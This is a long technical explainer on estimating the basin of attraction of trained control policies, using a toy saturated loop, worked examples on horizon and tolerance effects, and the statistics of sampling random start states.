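# Measuring the basin of attraction of a trained control policy

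## What the basin of attraction of a policy is

A control policy is a rule that takes the current state of a system and returns an action, such as a motor voltage for a cart that balances a pole or four rotor speeds for a quadcopter. Engineers can derive the rule by hand or train it by reinforcement learning. A trained policy is usually a neural network, which an algorithm adjusts by trial and error to increase a numerical score called the reward. Either kind of policy returns the system to the desired state from some starting states and fails from others. The starting states from which it succeeds make up its basin of attraction, also called the region of attraction in control theory.

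The basin matters in practice because a gust or a knock can put a machine into a state that nobody planned for, and the basin determines whether the machine recovers. It also matters to AI alignment research. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization as the movement of a whole physical system from a broad basin towards a small target. If this definition is right, the size of a policy's basin might measure how strongly the policy and its environment optimize.

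### The policy and its system as one loop

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the action, fixes what happens next. For a pole on a cart, the four numbers are the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The list must include the velocities because an upright pole that is swinging will move differently from one at rest.

Write s for the state, π for the policy, and T for the rule by which the environment turns a state and an action into the next state. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, put the pieces together as

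s(k+1) = T(s(k), π(s(k))).

Once training is over and the policy is fixed, the policy sets the action in each state, so each state determines the next one. The policy and the system it controls together form the closed loop, and a single run of the loop from a chosen starting state is a rollout. Many policies pick their actions at random during training, but as Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) note in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, engineers normally keep only the most probable action at test time, which makes the policy deterministic.

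The designer chooses the target set, the small set of states that counts as success. The closed-loop system determines the attractor, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside, that every trajectory starting close enough converges to, and that contains no smaller set with both properties. The target set and the attractor can differ. Long and colleagues observe that trained policies often settle near the target point rather than on it, so they exclude a small ball around that point from their stability test. If success required convergence to the exact point, a policy that held a pole slightly off vertical forever would have no basin. Counting a small region around the point as success avoids this problem.

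A set is invariant if the loop never leaves it once inside. Invariance alone does not mean the policy has succeeded, since a pole lying on the floor also stays there.

### A loop whose basin has an exact formula

It helps to have one example simple enough to solve completely. Take a state x that is a single number, with the target at zero. Left alone, x grows in proportion to itself, like the lean of a falling pole. The policy pushes back with twice the deviation, but its motor cannot push harder than 1:

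dx/dt = x − sat(2x),

where sat(z) equals z when z lies between −1 and 1, and otherwise equals whichever of those two limits is nearer.

Near zero the limit plays no part. For x between −1/2 and 1/2 the equation is dx/dt = x − 2x = −x, so x shrinks as e^(−t) and tends to zero. For x above 1/2 the motor is at full strength and the equation becomes dx/dt = x − 1, with the solution

x(t) = 1 + (x(0) − 1)e^t.

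For a positive start, the outcome now depends on the sign of x(0) − 1. If x(0) is between 1/2 and 1, the state falls to 1/2 at time ln(1/(2(1 − x(0)))) and then decays toward 0. Reaching 1/2 takes 1.6 time units from 0.9 and 3.9 from 0.99. A state that starts at exactly 1 stays there, because push and growth cancel. A state that starts at 1.01 moves away slowly at first, passes 2 after 4.6 time units, and never returns. Negative starts behave the same way with the signs reversed.

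So the basin is the open interval from −1 to 1. Over a test region from −2 to 2, meaning the bounded set of starts over which one measures, it fills exactly half. (Over −10 to 10 the same policy would score a tenth.)

Aoustin and Formal'skii (2010), in *Ball on a Beam*, solved the general case. Their unstable coordinate y obeys dy/dt = λy + du, with λ positive and the control u limited to size u₀. A clipped linear policy u = γy with λ + dγ < 0 has the basin |y| < |d|u₀/λ. Here λ = 1, d = −1, γ = 2 and u₀ = 1, which gives |x| < 1 again. They also note that no other controller with the same limit can have a larger basin, because past that edge even the maximum control is weaker than the growth. In their model of a ball on a tilting beam with a 19-volt motor, started at rest with the beam level, the edge is 6.8 centimetres from the centre, where the torque from the ball's weight equals the greatest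 torque the motor can hold. The basin therefore depends on the motor and the physics of the system as well as on the policy.

The policy in the toy loop is written by hand as a stand-in for a trained one. The correct answer is known to be one half, so any measurement method can be checked against it. A small neural network can reproduce this policy exactly with two ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and return zero for a negative one, since sat(2x) = ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x − 1) − 1.

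### Staying near, coming back, coming back from far away

Control theory distinguishes several properties that people casually call "stable". Replacing the 2 in sat(2x) with an adjustable gain lets us see them in the toy loop.

With a gain of 1, push and growth cancel at every point from −1 to 1, so a state moved to 0.1 stays at 0.1. The state never returns to the target, but it remains near it, which is called Lyapunov stability after Aleksandr Lyapunov, whose 1892 thesis founded the subject. With a gain of 2, the state also returns, and the target is asymptotically stable. Asymptotic stability only has to hold in some neighbourhood of the target, however small, so a target whose basin is a millionth of a unit wide can still be asymptotically stable.

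Testing a policy close to its target does not show how far its basin extends. Raising the gain to 10 makes the state decay nine times as fast near zero, as e^(−9t), but the basin still ends at −1 and 1. Lowering the gain to 1/2 shrinks the basin to the single point zero. Without the limit on the motor, the basin would have no edge, because a linear loop that returns from nearby states returns from all states. Real motors have limits, so the basin of a policy that stabilises an unstable system can be expected to have an edge somewhere.

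### Why a high reward says little about the basin

An average reward is computed from the start states used in training or testing and the states visited in rollouts from them. The basin of attraction is defined over all start states, including those that no rollout came near.

*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of how much freedom this leaves. It studies linear systems where the cost is the squared distance from the target and the training starts do not span the state space. Infinitely many controllers then reach the lowest possible training cost. They all agree on the training starts but can differ arbitrarily in the remaining directions.

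A two-dimensional version of one of their systems shows how this affects the basin. Let the next state be the present state (x₁, x₂) plus the action, and train only from the start (1, 0). A policy with action (−x₁, −x₂) sends every state to zero in one step, so its basin is the whole plane. A policy with action (−x₁, 0) has the same training cost, but it never moves the state (0, 1). Its basin is the horizontal axis, which has no area. Policy gradient, which adjusts a controller step by step along the slope of the cost, ends at the second policy if it starts from a controller whose action is always zero, because every rollout stays on the horizontal axis.

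Razin and colleagues also found the opposite. When the system itself carries rollouts into new directions, training tends to produce controllers that cope with unseen starts. They trained neural networks to steer a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadcopter, both of which fall during the first rounds of training and so pass through low positions. The resulting policies recovered almost perfectly from unseen starts below the trained ones. By altering the training objective, the researchers then produced networks that still did well from the trained starts but badly from the others. Training therefore often produces a large basin in some environments, but the training score does not show whether it has done so.

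Discounting can also allow a policy with the best possible score to have a tiny basin. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a cost that lies k steps ahead by γ^k, with γ below 1, so that later failures count for less. Long and colleagues discuss a system whose state doubles at each step unless the control intervenes, x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), with a cost of x² + u² per step. The policy with the lowest possible discounted cost stabilizes this system only if γ is greater than 1/3. At γ = 0.2, their formula gives an optimal policy under which x grows by about 38 percent per step, so the basin is the single point x = 0. Practitioners mostly use values of γ much closer to 1 (Nasir and Zenati trained their own agents with 0.99), so the example proves that an optimal policy can fail to stabilize a system, but it is little evidence that typical trained policies do.

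In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) measured the basin directly for trained networks. They trained two policies to balance a pole on a cart, one in a simplified linear model and one in a detailed model of their laboratory rig. Each rollout began with all four state variables within 0.08 of zero, and training continued until the policy kept the pole up for 1,950 steps of 0.01 seconds each, which both policies did. They then tested starts from a box that allowed positions and angles up to 0.2 and velocities up to 10, about 100,000 times the volume of the training region.

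| Policy trained in | Tested in | Starts recovered, of 80,979 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Linear model | 33% |
| Linear model | Detailed model | 20% |
| Detailed model | Detailed model | 57% |

Xu and Tran drew many of the starts from around earlier successes, so these percentages are not shares of the box. Some failures would also happen under any policy, because a cart moving at 10 metres per second crosses the permitted 0.4 metres of track in 0.04 seconds. Comparing the rows is still informative. Two policies that had met the same standard in training differed almost threefold on the detailed model, and trials on the real cart gave the same ranking. The first policy lost the pole or ran off the track in three of five trials and shook constantly in the other two, while the second recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees.

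A policy can also fail by getting stuck away from its goal, without falling. Nasir and Zenati took a ready-made policy for LunarLander, a standard simulated landing task, and started it at rest from positions across the screen. Some rollouts reached the pad, but many ended up in two long, arm-shaped regions away from it. When the researchers restarted the policy inside those regions, it did not reach the pad in the time they allowed. They examined only a two-dimensional slice of an eight-dimensional state space, and a finite run cannot prove that a trap is permanent. Still, the results are good evidence that this control loop has attractors its designers did not choose, each with its own basin.

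The same gap arises in theorems about inferring stability from data. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, a 2026 paper on finite-sample guarantees, assumes for its sample-based result that the start distribution gives positive probability density to every state whose cost is below some bound. Without such an assumption, part of that region could go unsampled no matter how much data one collected.

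### Basin size as a candidate measure of optimization

Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a target set from any state in a larger set, the basin, and keeps that tendency if disturbed on the way. The definition applies to the system as a whole and does not require a separate optimizer inside it. A ball in a valley qualifies, but billiard balls in motion do not, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle does not qualify either, because the states it preserves are the states it started from, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

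Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley recovers from changes to its position and speed. A system that also includes a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom can recover from a barrier across the slope as well, so it is a stronger optimizer. Flint grades this robustness by the number of dimensions in which a system can be disturbed and still recover, and by how large those disturbances can be, but does not propose basin volume as the measure.

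The basin still determines how robust the system is to pushes on its state. A review posted beneath the essay points out that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a push that leaves the state inside the basin cannot stop it from converging. The toy loop at rest recovers from any single push smaller than 1 and from no push of 1 or more. A bigger basin allows recovery from more pushes. If the basin is much larger than its target, the loop takes many possible starting states to few end states, and the ratio can be expressed in bits. The argument covers less than Flint intended, because the essay counts the physical memory of a robot's computer as part of the system, whereas the basin of a trained policy is defined with the network fixed and only the controlled state varying.

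Even a very small system can have an unexpected basin. Flint's first example is a few lines of code that find the square root of two by repeatedly stepping down the slope of (x² − 2)², with a step size of 0.001. Any start between 0 and about 15.9 reaches 1.414, but a start at −1 ends at −1.414, and a start at 0 never moves. From 20, the first step overshoots to −11.8 and the program settles on the negative root, while from −20 it settles on the positive one. From 23, the steps grow without limit. The essay gives the basin as every number the computer can represent, which is wrong for the code as printed.

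## Defining recovery before measuring it

The toy loop has a formula for its basin, but a trained network usually doesn't, so an engineer has to run the closed loop from many starts and decide whether each run recovered. That decision depends on how the engineer defines the state, the starts, the target, the safe range, the horizon and the treatment of randomness. Changing these definitions can change the measured basin more than changing the policy would. For example, the toy loop and a slightly biased copy of it, described below, both recover from exactly half of the test region from −2 to 2, but their measured basins are 0, 25, 42 or 50 percent, depending on the definition of recovery.

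### The state and the starts

A start state must include every quantity that affects the rest of the run, in addition to positions and velocities. A motor takes time to change its force, so the start state must include the motor's current force or rotor speed. If commands reach the motor after a delay, the start state must also include the commands sent but not yet received.

Some policies also have a memory. For example, a policy that receives an angle but no angular velocity may keep a running estimate of the velocity. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) handles policies with such an estimator by enlarging the state, so the basin is a set in the larger space. Resetting the memory to a fixed value before every rollout is simpler. This represents a machine that has just been switched on, but not one hit by a gust in mid-flight, when its memory holds something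 else. Resetting therefore measures only one slice of the full basin, and anyone who does it should publish the reset value.

A quick check for missing variables is to pause a simulated rollout halfway, record the listed variables, start a fresh rollout from those values, and compare the two continuations. If they differ by more than rounding error, the list is incomplete.

The next choice is how to draw the start states. Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025), in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems*, describe the likely disturbances by a probability distribution over start states. Basin stability is then the probability that a start drawn from this distribution lies in the basin. With a uniform distribution over a box, it equals the share of the box's volume that the basin fills. A uniform test is easy for another team to repeat and doesn't require knowing what disturbances the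 machine will meet, but the box may consist largely of states that never occur. A distribution fitted to the disturbances the machine actually meets better reflects whether it will recover in use, though the result depends on those disturbances as much as on the policy. If starts for the toy loop come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, its basin stability is 95 percent. The uniform box is probably the better default for comparing policies, and the fitted distribution is probably better for deciding whether to deploy a particular machine.

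The starting states used in training suit neither purpose, because they can leave out the states that follow a hard push. For example, one training task in *Adviser-Actor-Critic* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts a mass on a spring up to 2.4 units from the centre in each direction, but with velocity components of at most 0.1.

### The target and the way there

Haerter, Wagemakers and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Basin Tracking* that initial states can be sorted by whether they lead to any chosen condition, such as a set of oscillators moving in step. For a control policy, the usual target is a small ball around the goal. Defining the ball requires a distance, and differences in metres and radians must be weighted before they can be combined. Morr and colleagues suggest a weighted distance for mixed variables and a periodic one for angles, so that 359 degrees is one degree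 from upright (0 degrees).

In principle, the size of the ball hardly matters. Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding the first exit from the basin*, expect the share of starts that reach a return set to approach the true basin stability as the horizon grows, even if the set fills almost the whole basin. The set must lie inside the basin, and trajectories must cross its surface only inwards. A ball can break the second condition, because even a stable linear loop can carry a state away from the target before bringing it back. Schultz and colleagues instead use an ellipsoid computed from the linearized loop. A simpler safeguard is to require the state to stay in the ball for a while at the end of the run, as Xu and Tran did by checking the pole's angle over the final second of a 40-second run. The tolerance does matter when converting a basin into bits, because it sets the size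 of the target.

The definition of recovery must also settle whether a run counts if it leaves a safe range and comes back. Mathematically it does, but the cart's track ends, and a simulation that lets the cart travel past the end describes no real machine. However, a strict limit combines two properties in one score, because a run can then fail even though the loop would have returned to the target. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) reports them separately as basin stability and survivability, the share of runs that never leave a desirable region within the simulation time. A policy's evaluation can do the same. In the toy loop, a safe range of 0.9 either side of zero would cut the score from 50 to 45 percent without changing any trajectory.

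### Why a trained policy rarely rests at its goal

A goal is a rest point only if the policy's output there is exactly the action that holds the system still. For the toy loop that action is zero, and for a quadcopter it is the thrust that balances its weight. Training does not guarantee that a network outputs exactly this action. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) shows that near the equilibrium a network controller can reduce to linear feedback plus a constant. If the constant is zero and the feedback is stabilizing, the loop settles at the goal, but in general a trained network does not meet these conditions.

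In the biased copy of the toy loop, the policy pushes with sat(2x + 0.1) instead of sat(2x). Near zero the loop becomes dx/dt = −x − 0.1, which settles at −0.1. The motor's full strength is unchanged, so the starts that return are still those between −1 and 1. If a run must enter a target ball of radius 0.01 around zero and stay there, the measured basin is 0 percent. If a run only has to enter the ball, the measured basin is 25 percent, because every start from −0.01 up to 1 either begins in the ball or crosses it on the way to −0.1. Neither number usefully describes a loop that recovers from half the region and settles slightly to one side of zero.

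Control engineers call the gap that remains between the target and the actual state, once a system has settled, a steady-state error. Chen and colleagues blame low precision in learned control on inaccurate network approximation and poor training samples. When they commanded a real quadcopter to roll by 5 degrees, the policy without their correction failed to reach that angle. In *Lyapunov Function-guided Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (2025), the learned controller does not perfectly cancel the aircraft's own dynamics, and the tracking error can settle at a nonzero value.

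Other policies never come to rest and keep oscillating around the goal, as *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Quartz, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes. The paper also proves, under assumptions on the task and the discount factor, that a network close enough to the optimal policy brings the state into a small neighbourhood of the goal and keeps it there. This property, called practical stability, is weaker because it does not require the state to converge to the goal itself.

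Slow sampling can produce the same behaviour in the unbiased toy loop. Suppose the policy reads x only every 1.2 time units and holds its push constant in between. Close to zero, each step multiplies x by 2 − e^1.2 = −1.32, so the state jumps across zero and lands farther from it than before. The motor's limit stops these jumps from growing indefinitely, and x keeps moving around within 0.66 of zero. Every start between −1 and 1 still ends in that band, but almost none converge to zero.

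Three remedies are available.

To find a policy's actual attractor, one can run long rollouts, discard the early part and see where the states collect. *Effortless estimation of basins of attraction* (2021) automates this by dividing the state space into cells and detecting trajectories that keep returning to cells they have already visited. The user supplies a region that contains the attractors and chooses cells small enough to tell them apart. *Framework for global stability analysis of dynamical systems* (2023) lists a known fault of attractor searches, which is that they can mistake a sticky set, where trajectories linger before leaving, for an attractor. The designer still has to approve the attractors the search finds, since some are failures.

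**A designer can subtract the policy's output at the goal.** Quartz and colleagues do this after training, and *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) uses the same correction. If holding still takes a nonzero action, the designer adds that action back. Subtracting 0.1 from the biased policy before applying the motor's limit restores sat(2x) exactly, but subtracting it afterwards reduces the largest positive push to 0.9 and moves the upper edge of the basin from 1 to 0.9. The correction also changes the policy, so the corrected policy's basin describes the machine only if the machine runs the correction. Designers can avoid the correction by building the controller to keep the system at rest at the goal, as *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) does for every permitted value of the system's parameters.

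Accepting a tolerance ball around the goal leaves the policy unchanged and needs no search. For the biased loop, any radius comfortably above 0.1 works, and the measured basin returns to 50 percent. However, this supports only the weaker claim that the state ends up near the goal, and a radius chosen after looking at the results can make a bad policy look good. If the policy's owners will deploy it unchanged, the most honest option seems to be a ball whose radius comes from the task, such as how far off vertical is acceptable.

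Another fix, from Chen and colleagues, shifts the policy's goal according to the current error, its rate of change and the accumulated past error. Using the accumulated error can remove a constant offset, but it has to be stored, so it becomes part of the state.

### Testing local stability

Once the loop has a rest point, a short calculation usually shows whether nearby states return to it. Write F for the rule that takes one state of the closed loop to the next, and s* for the rest point. Nudge each state variable in turn by a small amount h in both directions and compute

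column j of A = [F(s* + h e_j) − F(s* − h e_j)] / 2h,

where e_j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. A small deviation d from the rest point becomes approximately Ad after one step. If every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below 1, small deviations die out and the rest point is asymptotically stable. If any eigenvalue has magnitude above 1, it is unstable. For a loop in continuous time, the same recipe applied to the rate of change ds/dt gives a matrix whose eigenvalues must all have negative real parts. An eigenvalue exactly on the border leaves the question open.

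The toy loop has a single eigenvalue, 1 − 2 = −1, so it passes. With a gain of 1/2, the eigenvalue is +1/2 and the loop fails. With a gain of 1, the eigenvalue is zero.

A pole near upright shows why velocities matter. In suitable units its angle θ obeys θ″ = θ − kθ − cθ′, where k is the policy's response to the angle and c its response to the angular velocity. The eigenvalues λ solve

λ² + cλ + (k − 1) = 0.

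With k = 2 and c = 1, the eigenvalues are −0.5 ± 0.87i, and the pole swings less and less until it settles. If the policy does not use the velocity, c is zero and, with k still 2, the eigenvalues are ±i. In this linear model the pole then sways forever, however precisely the policy responds to the angle.

A ReLU network's slope jumps at kinks, and the matrix A may not exist at a rest point that lies on one. The test must also use the same sampling period and corrections as the rollouts. Subtracting an offset moves the rest point to where the network may have a different slope, and the new rest point can be unstable. In *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026) had to set aside nine of 48 policies because they failed this test after the correction, including six that had previously settled close to the goal. It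 makes more sense to measure the uncorrected version of such a policy with a tolerance ball.

### The horizon

Morr and colleagues note that in many smooth systems, convergence time grows to infinity as the starting state approaches the basin boundary. A rollout of finite length therefore ends before some starting states just inside the boundary have returned, and they are not counted as part of the basin.

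The toy loop shows how wide the strip can be. To the ln(1/(2(1 − x(0)))) time units that a start between 1/2 and 1 needs to fall to 1/2, add another ln(1/(2ε)) for the decay to the tolerance ε. Setting the total equal to the horizon T and solving for the start gives the largest start that counts as a success:

x_max = 1 − e^(−T)/(4ε), provided T is at least ln(1/(2ε)).

For ε = 0.01 and T = 5, this is 1 − 25e^(−5) = 0.83. The measured basin runs from −0.83 to 0.83 and fills 41.6 percent of the test region instead of 50 percent. A test lasting five time units misses a sixth of the basin, even though small deviations shrink by a factor of e in each unit.

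| Horizon | Largest start counted | Share of test region |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.12 | 6.1% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 41.6% |
| 10 | 0.9989 | 49.94% |
| 20 | 0.99999995 | 50.00% |

Doubling the horizon can reveal the error even when the right answer is unknown. Going from 5 to 10 raises the estimate by 8.4 percentage points, so 5 was too short. Going from 10 to 20 raises it by 0.06 points, far less than the random error of a test with 10,000 starts.

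Tolerance and horizon have to change together. If the experimenter tightens the tolerance to 0.001 but leaves the horizon at 5, the estimate falls to 7.4 percent, although the loop is the same. The toy loop needs ln 10, or about 2.3, extra time units for each tenfold tightening. Schultz and colleagues found the same pattern in a damped, driven pendulum simulated from 20,000 starting states. Nearly all the trajectories that ever returned did so within about 60 time units at a tolerance of 0.1, and within about 100 at 0.01. (They measured tolerance by how much a displacement shifts the distribution of the next disturbance. Near the target, this shift is proportional to distance.) The pendulum's eigenvalues have real part −0.05, so the expected increase is 2.3/0.05 = 46 time units, close to the observed 40.

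They also describe a way to run the check with one batch of rollouts. Each rollout continues until it enters the return set or reaches a long cut-off time, and the recorded entry times give the estimated share for every horizon up to the cut-off. If the curve of these estimates is still rising at the end, the cut-off was too short. A flat curve is good evidence that the cut-off was long enough, but it isn't proof, since a few starts may stay near a sticky set and return much later.

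It also helps to label unfinished runs as undecided. In the toy loop, a state that passes 2 never comes back, so leaving the test region counts as failure. At horizon 5, 41.6 percent of starts have reached the target, 49.7 percent have left, and the other 8.8 percent are undecided. The basin's true share of starts therefore lies between 41.6 percent, which counts every undecided run as a failure, and 50.3 percent, which counts every one as a recovery. At horizon 10 these bounds are only 0.06 percentage points apart. For a real system, the bounds are valid only if a state that leaves the chosen range cannot return.

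### Noise-free or sampled actions

The noise-free version of a policy always takes the mean or most probable action. Its basin is an ordinary set, so each starting state is either inside or outside it. Quartz and colleagues recommend this version for stabilization, and in their experiments policies that sampled their actions generally did poorly.

If the deployed policy samples its actions, the noise-free basin belongs to a different closed loop. Each start then has a probability of success rather than a fixed outcome. *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018) extends basin stability to this case by averaging these probabilities over the start distribution, which one can again estimate by sampling. The definition of success must also change, because noise that never fades prevents convergence to a point. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement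 Technique* (2026) uses a workable definition, which requires the state to stay within a chosen distance of the goal after some finite time, with at least a stated probability.

When a policy samples its actions, the definition of recovery must also include the time horizon. Suppose the toy policy added fresh Gaussian noise to its command at every step, before the motor's limit was applied. Eventually a series of draws would push the state past 1, so the probability of staying near zero forever would be zero from every start. The probability of recovering within 10 time units and staying near zero for 100 is a useful measure, and extending the horizon indefinitely would not improve it.

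### A specification another team could repeat

The specification should also include the numerical method. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) found that when basins are finely interleaved, rounding errors can change the estimate at least as much as the random choice of starts does. The table gives a complete specification for the unbiased toy loop and the additional details needed for a real machine.

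| Item | Toy loop | Further details for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | dx/dt = x − sat(2x), acting continuously | Model version, sampling period, delays |
| State | x | Velocities, actuator states, policy memory and its reset value |
| Policy | Noise-free, no offset correction | Saved network weights, mean or sampled action |
| Starts | Uniform from −2 to 2 | Limits and units for every variable |
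| Target | x within 0.01 of zero | Weights in the distance, treatment of angles |
| Success | Enters the target by the horizon and stays for 1 further time unit | Whether the target is the goal or a measured attractor |
| Failure | x passes 2 or −2 | Safe range, and the score without it |
| Horizon | 10, repeated at 20 | Share of undecided runs at each horizon |
| Local test | Eigenvalue −1 at x = 0 | Rest point used, all eigenvalues |
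| Numerics | Fourth-order Runge–Kutta, step 0.001, double precision | Simulator version and contact settings |
| Expected share | 49.94%, then 50.00% | None known in advance |

If a team also publishes each initial state with its entry and exit times, others can recompute the result for any shorter horizon without rerunning the control loop.

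## Estimating basin size from random start states

The simplest way to estimate the size of a basin is to start the closed loop from many random states and count the runs that recover. This method works on any policy and needs only a simulator and a rule for deciding whether a run has recovered. The estimate has a known random error, but it does not prove whether the states between the sampled ones recover.

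### Counting recoveries

Paul Schultz, Peter Menck and colleagues give the procedure in four steps in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*:

1. Draw N independent start states from the chosen distribution.
2. Run the closed loop from each one until it is clear whether the run recovers.
3. Count the recoveries, M.
4. Report M/N as the estimate of the basin stability p.

Each run recovers with probability p, so M follows a binomial distribution and the estimate has standard error √(p(1 − p)/N). In practice, M/N replaces the unknown p in this formula. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. If 510 of 1,000 uniform starts between −2 and 2 recover in the toy loop, the estimate is 51 percent with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The usual 95 percent interval extends two standard errors either way, from 48 to 54 percent, and contains the true value of 50 percent.

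The number of state variables does not appear in the formula, because each rollout contributes a single yes or no, and the spread of that outcome depends only on p. In *Basins with Tentacles*, Zhang and Strogatz (2021) simulated a ring of 83 oscillators, each pulled towards the phases of its two neighbours, which can settle into any of 41 stable patterns. A grid with ten points per axis would need about 10^83 starts. A million random starts were enough to measure a basin that fills about one part in 3,000 of the state space, with a relative error of about 5 percent. With more dimensions, each rollout still takes longer to compute and may take longer to converge.

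Comparing two policies takes fewer rollouts if both run from the same starts. Suppose a weaker motor cuts the largest push in the toy loop from 1 to 0.9, which shrinks the basin from 50 to 45 percent of the test region. With 1,000 separate starts for each version, the 5-point difference has a standard error of 2.2 points and could be noise. With 1,000 shared starts, the standard error is 0.7 points, because only the starts on which the two versions disagree add noise. Each policy still needs its own full batch of rollouts, though. As *Bayesian Basin Tracking* notes, standard sampling treats each new setting of a system as a separate problem, so tracking a basin through 50 saved versions of a network takes 50 full batches.

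### When every run recovers

If all N runs recover, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true failure rate is still uncertain. A better measure of this uncertainty is the largest failure rate that could plausibly have produced no failures. If a policy fails from a share f of starts, all N runs recover with probability (1 − f)^N. This probability falls to 5 percent when f is about 3/N, so 1,000 runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence. If no run recovers, the same bound applies to the share of starts in the basin.

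The Clopper–Pearson interval extends this reasoning to any count by keeping every value of p that would not make the observed count too improbable. Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024) use it for their error bars in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* uses a quicker correction, adding one imaginary run, half a success and half a failure, to the 200 rollouts for each node of a simulated power grid. With 200 recoveries out of 200, this gives 99.75 percent with a standard error of 0.35 points. The exact bound is safer to publish because it allows a failure rate of up to 1.5 percent, more than three standard errors from that estimate.

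A test of 1,000 runs without a failure is limited evidence that a policy is reliable. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for a policy on the Go2, a four-legged robot. A policy with that failure rate would pass such a test about 70 percent of the time. It would fail on average once in about 2,800 runs, so observing a hundred failures would take about 280,000.

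### The price of a small basin

The relative error, which is the standard error divided by p, is the useful figure for small basins. It equals √((1 − p)/(pN)), or about 1/√(pN) when p is small. Since pN is the expected number of recoveries, a relative error of 10 percent requires about 100 recoveries, however small the basin is. A basin that fills one millionth of the test region therefore requires about 100 million rollouts, which would take 28 hours in a simulator at one millisecond per rollout, or 63 years on a laboratory rig at 20 seconds per rollout.

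With fewer runs, random sampling can miss small basins entirely. Zhang and Strogatz drew 10 million starts and never reached 24 of their 41 stable patterns, although all 24 have basins. An estimate of zero for each of those basins has a tiny absolute error, but it doesn't distinguish a basin of one part in a billion from one of one part in a trillion. Likewise, when a policy's basin fills nearly the whole test region, a sample may contain no failures, and the resulting estimate of zero doesn't show how rare failures are.

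### Why basins look small in many dimensions

The error formula has no dimension in it, but p usually does. Take a basin shaped like a ball of radius 1 and a test region that is the smallest cube around it, with sides of length 2. In d dimensions the ball fills a share

π^(d/2) / (2^d Γ(d/2 + 1))

of the cube, where Γ is the function that extends the factorial, with Γ(k + 1) = k! for whole numbers k.

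| State variables | Share of the cube inside the ball | Rollouts for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.5% | 27 |
| 4 | 30.8% | 224 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 40,000 |
| 12 | 0.033% | 307,000 |
| 20 | 0.0000025% | 4.1 billion |

Most of the volume of a high-dimensional box lies towards its corners, outside the largest ball that fits inside it. In a ten-dimensional cube whose faces are each 1 unit from the centre, the 1,024 corners are each 3.2 units away. A start near a corner has most of its variables far from the target at once. A quadcopter with 12 state variables, for example, would be badly tilted, spinning, displaced and moving fast. A policy that can recover from each of these disturbances alone may recover from almost none of the starts in the box.

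A small difference in the size of disturbance two policies can recover from produces a larger difference in basin volume as the number of state dimensions increases. If the largest disturbance one policy can recover from is 10 percent smaller than the other's in every direction, its basin has 81 percent of the other's area in two dimensions, but only 35 percent of its volume in ten.

A box that fits the basin more tightly raises p. *On the Tightness and Computational Tractability of Higher-Dimensional Confidence Sequences* (2026) reports experiments on a statistics problem where it was possible to compute a tight box around the set being measured. Box sampling still worked at 20 dimensions but was much worse by 50. Measuring a trained policy's basin is harder because the extent of the basin is unknown, and a box that is too tight cuts part of it off.

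### Spreading the starts evenly

Independent random starts clump in some places and leave gaps in others. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the test region into cells and drawing a fixed number of starts from each. For the toy loop, this could mean dividing the range from −2 to 2 into 1,000 equal intervals and drawing one start from each. At most two intervals contain an edge of the basin, and only starts in those intervals have an uncertain outcome. The standard error is then at most 0.07 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 independent starts.

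Stratification helps less in higher dimensions because a larger share of the cells touches the boundary. For a smooth boundary and one start per cell, the standard error shrinks roughly as N^(−1/2 − 1/(2d)), compared with N^(−1/2) for independent starts. With a million starts, stratification makes the error about 1,000 times smaller in one dimension, six times smaller in four and less than two times smaller in twelve, where a million cells allow only about three divisions per axis. Stratifying in proportion to volume never makes the error larger, but the binomial formula overstates the error, and one start per cell gives no way to measure the spread inside a cell. Repeating the whole design a few times with fresh random numbers gives a valid estimate of the error.

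Marti and Leonel (2026), in *Multistability in the Duffing-Holmes oscillator*, combined stratification with a symmetry. They studied a particle shaken back and forth between two wells, whose equations stay the same if one swaps the wells and shifts time by half a driving period. The outcome from one start therefore determines the outcome from its mirror image. They used 4,096 starts per setting but simulated only half of them, and the stated standard error of at most 1.1 points is what 2,048 independent runs would give. At one setting, more than a third of the runs had not settled when the simulation ended, a horizon error that no sampling design removes. A pole on a cart also has a mirror symmetry, but a trained network's responses need not be symmetric. In Xu and Tran's trials on a real cart, their better policy recovered faster from taps in one direction than in the other, a difference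 that mirroring the starts would have hidden.

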